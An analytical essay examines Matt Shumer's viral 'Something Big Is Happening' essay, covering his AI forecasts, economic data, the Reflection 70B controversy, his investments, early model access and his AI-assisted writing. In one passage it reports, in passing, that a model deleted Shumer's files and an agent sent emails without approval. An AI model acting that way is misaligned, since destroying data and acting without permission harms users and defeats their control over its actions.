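Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed with Shumer about what AI can do and objected mainly to the essay's fearful tone. They saw a contradiction between his claim that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and his account of building apps that anyone could ask for, but the two are compatible, since a few companies can decide what the models are able to do even if millions of people decide how to use them. Their complaint about tone is stronger,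 because an essay that opens with a pandemic that killed millions will frighten people whatever its author intended.

Shumer replied that he had not meant to scare anyone. On CNBC's Power Lunch he said his "core message" was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. He also argued in interviews that even a 20% chance of being right would justify a warning. That is a good argument for modest precautions such as saving money and trying the tools, but a weaker one for steering a child away from a profession. The 20% argument is also far more tentative than the essay, where he told readers "we're not making predictions" and said he was describing what had already happened to people like him.

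### The forecasts in December 2026

The predictions are Shumer's own, except for some by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom he cites with approval. Where a forecast gives only a number of years, the dates below count from the essay's publication.

| Forecast | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If AI "kind of works" on a task, it will do it near perfectly in six months | August 2026 | Due: wrong as a general rule |
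| The capability for "massive disruption" could arrive | End of 2026 | Due: strong evidence in software, much weaker elsewhere |
| The models of February 2026 will be obsolete | February 2027 | Not yet due: newer models have already overtaken them |
| AI works independently for days | February 2027 | Not yet due: on course, by METR's measure |
| AI is much smarter than almost all humans at almost all tasks (Amodei) | 2026 or 2027 | Not yet due |
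| AI builds its successor autonomously (Amodei) | 2027 to 2028 | Not yet due |
| AI works for weeks, then on month-long projects | February 2028 and 2029 | Not yet due |
| AI eliminates half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Amodei) | 2027 to 2031 | Not yet due |
| Other workers find that AI does their job better than they do | One to five years, or less | Too vague: no measure of "better" |
| The next few years will be "disorienting" | 2028 to 2031 | Too vague |
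| No work on a computer is safe | "Medium term" | Too vague |

Shumer's timeline was shorter on his own website than in Fortune. In both versions, he reports that people building AI expect it to affect other professions in one to five years, and that some say less. Weeks quotes him as adding in the longer website version, "I think 'less' is more likely."

Shumer's six-month rule has worked in some cases. Toumbourou's game, barely worth playing in June, was fun by November. But Shumer said readers could be "almost certain" of such progress, and his own reviews include a counterexample. In February he thought agents could already work alone for hours, but in September, when he had a much stronger model, he wrote that long-running autonomy was still not solved.

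The forecast about "massive disruption" concerns what AI can do, and in software the evidence for it is strong. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. This kind of job suits an agent unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt. That figure would include changes for which a programmer only described what to build, as Shumer does, so although people were involved in most changes, they may not have done most of the work.

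Everyday work inside the AI companies also looks much harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the trend overstates what agents can do in the companies that build them, it is a poor guide to when they could run an insurance office.

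The economic effects have been modest so far. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, which fits Shumer's view that the change starts in technology. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of the range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

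Shumer expected the economy to lag behind the technology, so these figures don't refute him. They do weaken the case for the essay's sense of emergency, because AI has not noticeably changed national productivity in ten months, while Covid disrupted daily life in three weeks. The figures also can't settle Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, because companies could stop hiring juniors long before total output or profits changed much. Testing that forecast requires comparing the hiring and employment of young office workers with those of older colleagues in the same occupations.

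## How have Reflection 70B and his business interests affected his credibility?

Shumer's forecasts rely heavily on his own account of his work, so readers have good reason to ask how far they can trust him. Critics of the February 2026 essay pointed to Reflection 70B and to his investments in AI companies. He also depends on AI companies for early access to their models. He does not appear to have lost his audience over any of this.

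### From September 2024 to February 2026

Some early coverage of Reflection gave Shumer the benefit of the doubt. The Decoder considered it unlikely but not impossible that a small startup had found a training method the large laboratories had missed. Even after there were signs that Claude was behind the private interface, DailyAI asked whether skeptics were "a little premature in calling Shumer a grifter". The fraud accusation then spread beyond AI researchers to consumer technology sites such as Tom's Guide, which covered it in *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*.

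Air Street Press, which thought the affair looked like fraud, also blamed the people who had spread Shumer's claims. VentureBeat had repeated them without verification, hosting companies had rushed to offer the model, and influencers on X stood to gain from dramatic news. OpenAI's head of applied research admitted believing the claims before testing the model. Air Street suggested questions to ask about any such announcement, including who else has validated the scores and whether the people behind it are open about conflicts of interest. It added that debunkings often get less attention than the original hype.

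That was true of many people who read Shumer's essay 17 months later. In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, Nahman describes reading it in bed with her chest tightening, before she knew he had a record of exaggerating. Marcus reminded his readers of Shumer's "apparently exaggerated claims" about a model that "many people saw [as] a fraud". Kumar's *Something Big Is Being Sold* and VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral* also mention the affair.

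LowEndBox's *AI Fraudster Matt Shumer Wrote "Something Big is Happening"* made the strongest accusations, treating it as fact that Shumer committed fraud and that Reflection was a wrapper for Claude. Nobody has established either claim. The allegation about Claude concerns the private interface, not the weights that people downloaded, and Chaudhary, who said he ran the interface, denied it.

Other coverage left Reflection out, including Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, which quoted people who accused Shumer of lying or of having a vested interest, and SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million*, which largely endorsed the essay. Chilson and Frazier attacked the essay without mentioning Reflection, but doing so would have done little to help their argument because they accepted what Shumer wrote about AI's abilities.

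Fortune's author biography lists two companies Shumer founded in high school, one for medical virtual reality and one for sporting goods, but doesn't mention Reflection 70B. It also says that OthersideAI uses "systems like GPT-3", a model from 2020. Fortune probably reused a biography written before the Reflection affair, so the omission looks like carelessness.

The Fortune version of the essay doesn't mention Reflection either, and it is unclear whether Shumer answered the people who brought it up again. Kumar complained that Shumer "never fully explained the discrepancies." That is mostly right, although Kumar overlooked Shumer's 2024 post-mortem. In it, Shumer explained how he came to publish scores he hadn't checked, but not why outsiders got much lower ones.

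### What depends on his word

VibeCodeHQ recommended judging the essay by its sources rather than by Shumer's authority, which works for the parts that have sources. Kumar checked the essay claim by claim and concluded that "almost nothing in the post is a lie". METR did publish the measurements Shumer cited, OpenAI described its model as instrumental in creating itself, and Amodei made the forecasts.

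Kumar complained that Shumer had removed the context. For instance, Amodei's statement that AI "may be only 1-2 years away" from building its successor autonomously came from an essay about risks, and other chief executives at Davos had publicly disagreed with Amodei's forecast about jobs. These are fair criticisms of Shumer's essay, but readers can look up the missing context, so his record with Reflection makes little difference here.

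His claims about what the models can do are harder to check. But anyone could pay to use the models he praised in 2026, while the better version of Reflection was available only through a private interface in September 2024. Harry Khachatrian, a software engineer and film critic quoted by Mediaite, wrote that Shumer was "lying for engagement" and that AI "can't do any of what's described here". That was too strong even in February, since Every's testers had found that Codex could work alone for long periods, and a skilled programmer told Marcus that the essay matched his own experience, except that the right answer came out only "sometimes".

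The disagreement is between "sometimes" and Shumer's "usually perfect", and readers have only his word for the latter. Kumar pointed out that Shumer didn't name the app, say how complex it was, or describe what happened when real users tried it. *Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* (2026), a line-by-line critique by a former investment banker, asked how long he had spent on the prompt and how much he needed to know to write it. A list of every job he gave the models that month, including the failures, would answer most of these questions. The managing partner who told him that AI was like a team of associates is anonymous, so readers can't check that story either.

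Reflection matters most for claims like these. Shumer says that in 2024 he published scores someone else had given him without properly checking them himself. Even if nobody meant to deceive, this is a reason to wonder how closely he examined an app before calling it perfect. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the app existed or mostly worked. Business AI's *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* takes roughly this position, accepting his experience but rejecting the conclusions he drew from it.

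Shumer wrote that anyone who still thought AI was hitting a wall had not used the current models, was relying on experience from 2024, or "has an incentive to downplay what's happening". Kumar objected that this disqualifies skeptics without answering them. He also called it unfalsifiable, which goes a little too far, because a skeptic can pay $20 and try a current model. But Shumer didn't say what result would change his mind, and his argument for discounting skeptics who have incentives also applies to him, given his business interests.

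### Investments and disclosure

Shumer's company sold an AI writing assistant, and he invests in other AI companies. His X profile lists the AI chip designers Groq and Etched, along with Spawn, Daytona and OpenRouter. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, briefly offered Reflection in September 2024 before withdrawing it. Investments like these should become more valuable as businesses use more AI.

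Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, also quoted by Mediaite, joked that a man who sells AI tools had told everyone the only way out was "to pay for AI tools like his". *Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* called the essay "part of the sales funnel". But Shumer recommended Claude and ChatGPT, which compete with his own product, HyperWrite, for people who want help with writing.

He stood to gain attention more directly. In the essay he invited readers to follow him on X to learn which model was best at any time, and he ended his GPT-5.3-Codex review with a similar invitation. A large following helps an investor who wants founders to know his name. It also helps someone who gives paid talks, as Kumar noted Shumer does. Nahman added that X pays users whose posts go viral, though it isn't clear whether Shumer earned anything that way.

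Shumer's essay also suggests that a lawyer upload an entire contract and that an accountant upload a client's full tax return. He doesn't mention confidentiality in Fortune's version, an omission that suits AI companies, and the former banker criticized him for ignoring data privacy. He may simply have been enthusiastic, but a lawyer or accountant who followed the advice without checking the rules on client data could get into serious trouble.

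When Shumer launched Reflection, he praised Glaive's training data without mentioning that he had invested in the company. He later disclosed the investment and called it small, according to VentureBeat. The timing matters more than the size, because readers needed to know about the investment when deciding whether to believe the praise.

Shumer handled disclosure better in February 2026, when he disclosed his investment in AgentRelay in his GPT-5.3-Codex review, right beside his account of using its software. The disclosure was useful because he called the results "absolutely incredible".

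The essay only partly disclosed Shumer's interests. Near the beginning, he told readers that he had spent six years building an AI startup and investing in the field, but he named none of his investments. His website also described his investing in general terms. A statement there helps people who look for it, but many people will see a post praising a company without opening his website or profile. Two cases, Glaive and AgentRelay, are too few to show whether he now discloses his stakes consistently.

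### Early access

A company that gives Shumer early access to its models can withdraw it, which gives him a reason to write favorably about them even if nobody asks him to. Early access also lets him publish on release day, when interest is highest and few readers have been able to try the model.

His treatment of Anthropic partly tests this. In November 2025 he said that Anthropic gave him no early access. A few months later, in a review of an OpenAI model that he had received early, he still praised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which he used by default for quick work. By November 2026 he was testing Fable 5.2 before its release, and he called it the best model ever created. Early access may have made him warmer, but he liked Anthropic's models without it, and other testers and benchmark scores also put Fable 5.2 at or near the top.

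Shumer also publishes faults, including serious ones. He reported that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted his files and that an agent sent emails without approval. A reviewer who cared only about pleasing the companies would have left those out. He also does not review everything he is given. He had early access to OpenAI's Codex app for the Mac but chose not to review it because the new model interested him more. He did mention in passing that the app was good and had a few bugs.

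A more likely problem is that early access encourages hasty verdicts. His first description of GPT-5 was too generous because he had not yet found its limits, and an independent reviewer with the same few weeks could have made the same mistake. If companies mostly choose testers who are excited about new models, the first reviews will also be too favorable overall, even when every reviewer is honest.

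The essay has the same problem. Shumer told New York magazine that trying GPT-5.3-Codex had moved him to write it (*Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You*, 2026, copied by QOSHE). He published it four days after the model's release, so he was telling millions of people to prepare for upheaval based on a first impression, and some of his first impressions have not lasted.

### AI's part in the essay

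In the same interview, Shumer said AI had helped him write the essay. He gave a model articles he admired, explained where he agreed and disagreed with them, and had it ask him questions. He spent more than an hour answering the first round, then repeated the process. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M view AI essay* (2026) adds that the model was Claude, and that he wrote the first draft himself, then asked it for criticism and help with wording.

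Some readers had already guessed that Shumer used AI to write the essay. According to Mediaite, Jeffrey Bilbro, editor of Front Porch Republic, called it "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest. Pavón had "no doubt" that Shumer had used AI. A friend of Marcus instead asked why Shumer, who had thanked three people for reviewing his drafts, hadn't left the reviewing, or even the writing, to AI.

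Shumer said he had posted about using AI because he thought people should know. Fortune's version includes thanks to the three human reviewers, one of them his co-founder Kuperberg, but doesn't mention that Shumer used AI.

He didn't think AI's help weakened the essay. He said it was "clearly good enough" because it had drawn millions of views with that help. Megan McArdle of The Washington Post, also quoted by Mediaite, made a similar argument. She wrote that if AI-generated word salad could persuade people that AI would be hugely disruptive, they should take that as evidence that it would be.

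The essay is good evidence that AI can help someone write persuasively, which is part of many office jobs. But Shumer spent hours working with an AI on it, answering questions, drafting and revising, so it offers little support for his claim that he can describe a result and walk away.

Shumer's use of AI doesn't make the essay's argument wrong, and Kumar disclosed that he drafted his own critique with AI's help. It matters more for Shumer's personal testimony. He writes that his app was "usually perfect" and that he isn't exaggerating, and readers need to know that he chose those words carefully. A model asked to improve the phrasing can easily make a claim stronger than its author meant. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and Shumer is responsible for the wording either way.

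### Reach and reliability

Shumer's standing largely survived the Reflection affair. OpenAI gave him early access to GPT-5 less than a year later, and he was still getting early access to models in November 2026. Fortune published his essay, which drew more than 80 million views on X, but ran it as commentary and did not endorse it. The magazine also published Chilson and Frazier's rebuttal and its own critical article, *The flawed assumptions behind Matt Shumer's viral X post*, which called him an "AI Influencer".

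The view count is also easy to misread. SmarterX wrote that 72 million views equaled more than a third of X's users, but X can count the same person several times, and a view doesn't mean that someone read all 5,000 words. Some readers were looking for mistakes.

The essay's frightening message was also well timed. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026) noted that the essay spread during heavy selling of shares in software and finance companies that AI seemed likely to hurt. VibeCodeHQ thought the essay put into words a worry that many office workers already had. The sell-off and the existing worry would both have helped it spread whether or not its forecasts were right.

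Shumer's continued early access is also weak evidence of his accuracy, because a company launching a product has an obvious reason to choose testers with large audiences. The clearest example of popularity coming before evidence is his own Reflection 70B, which was the top trending model on Hugging Face within a day of its launch, before Artificial Analysis had published any tests of it.
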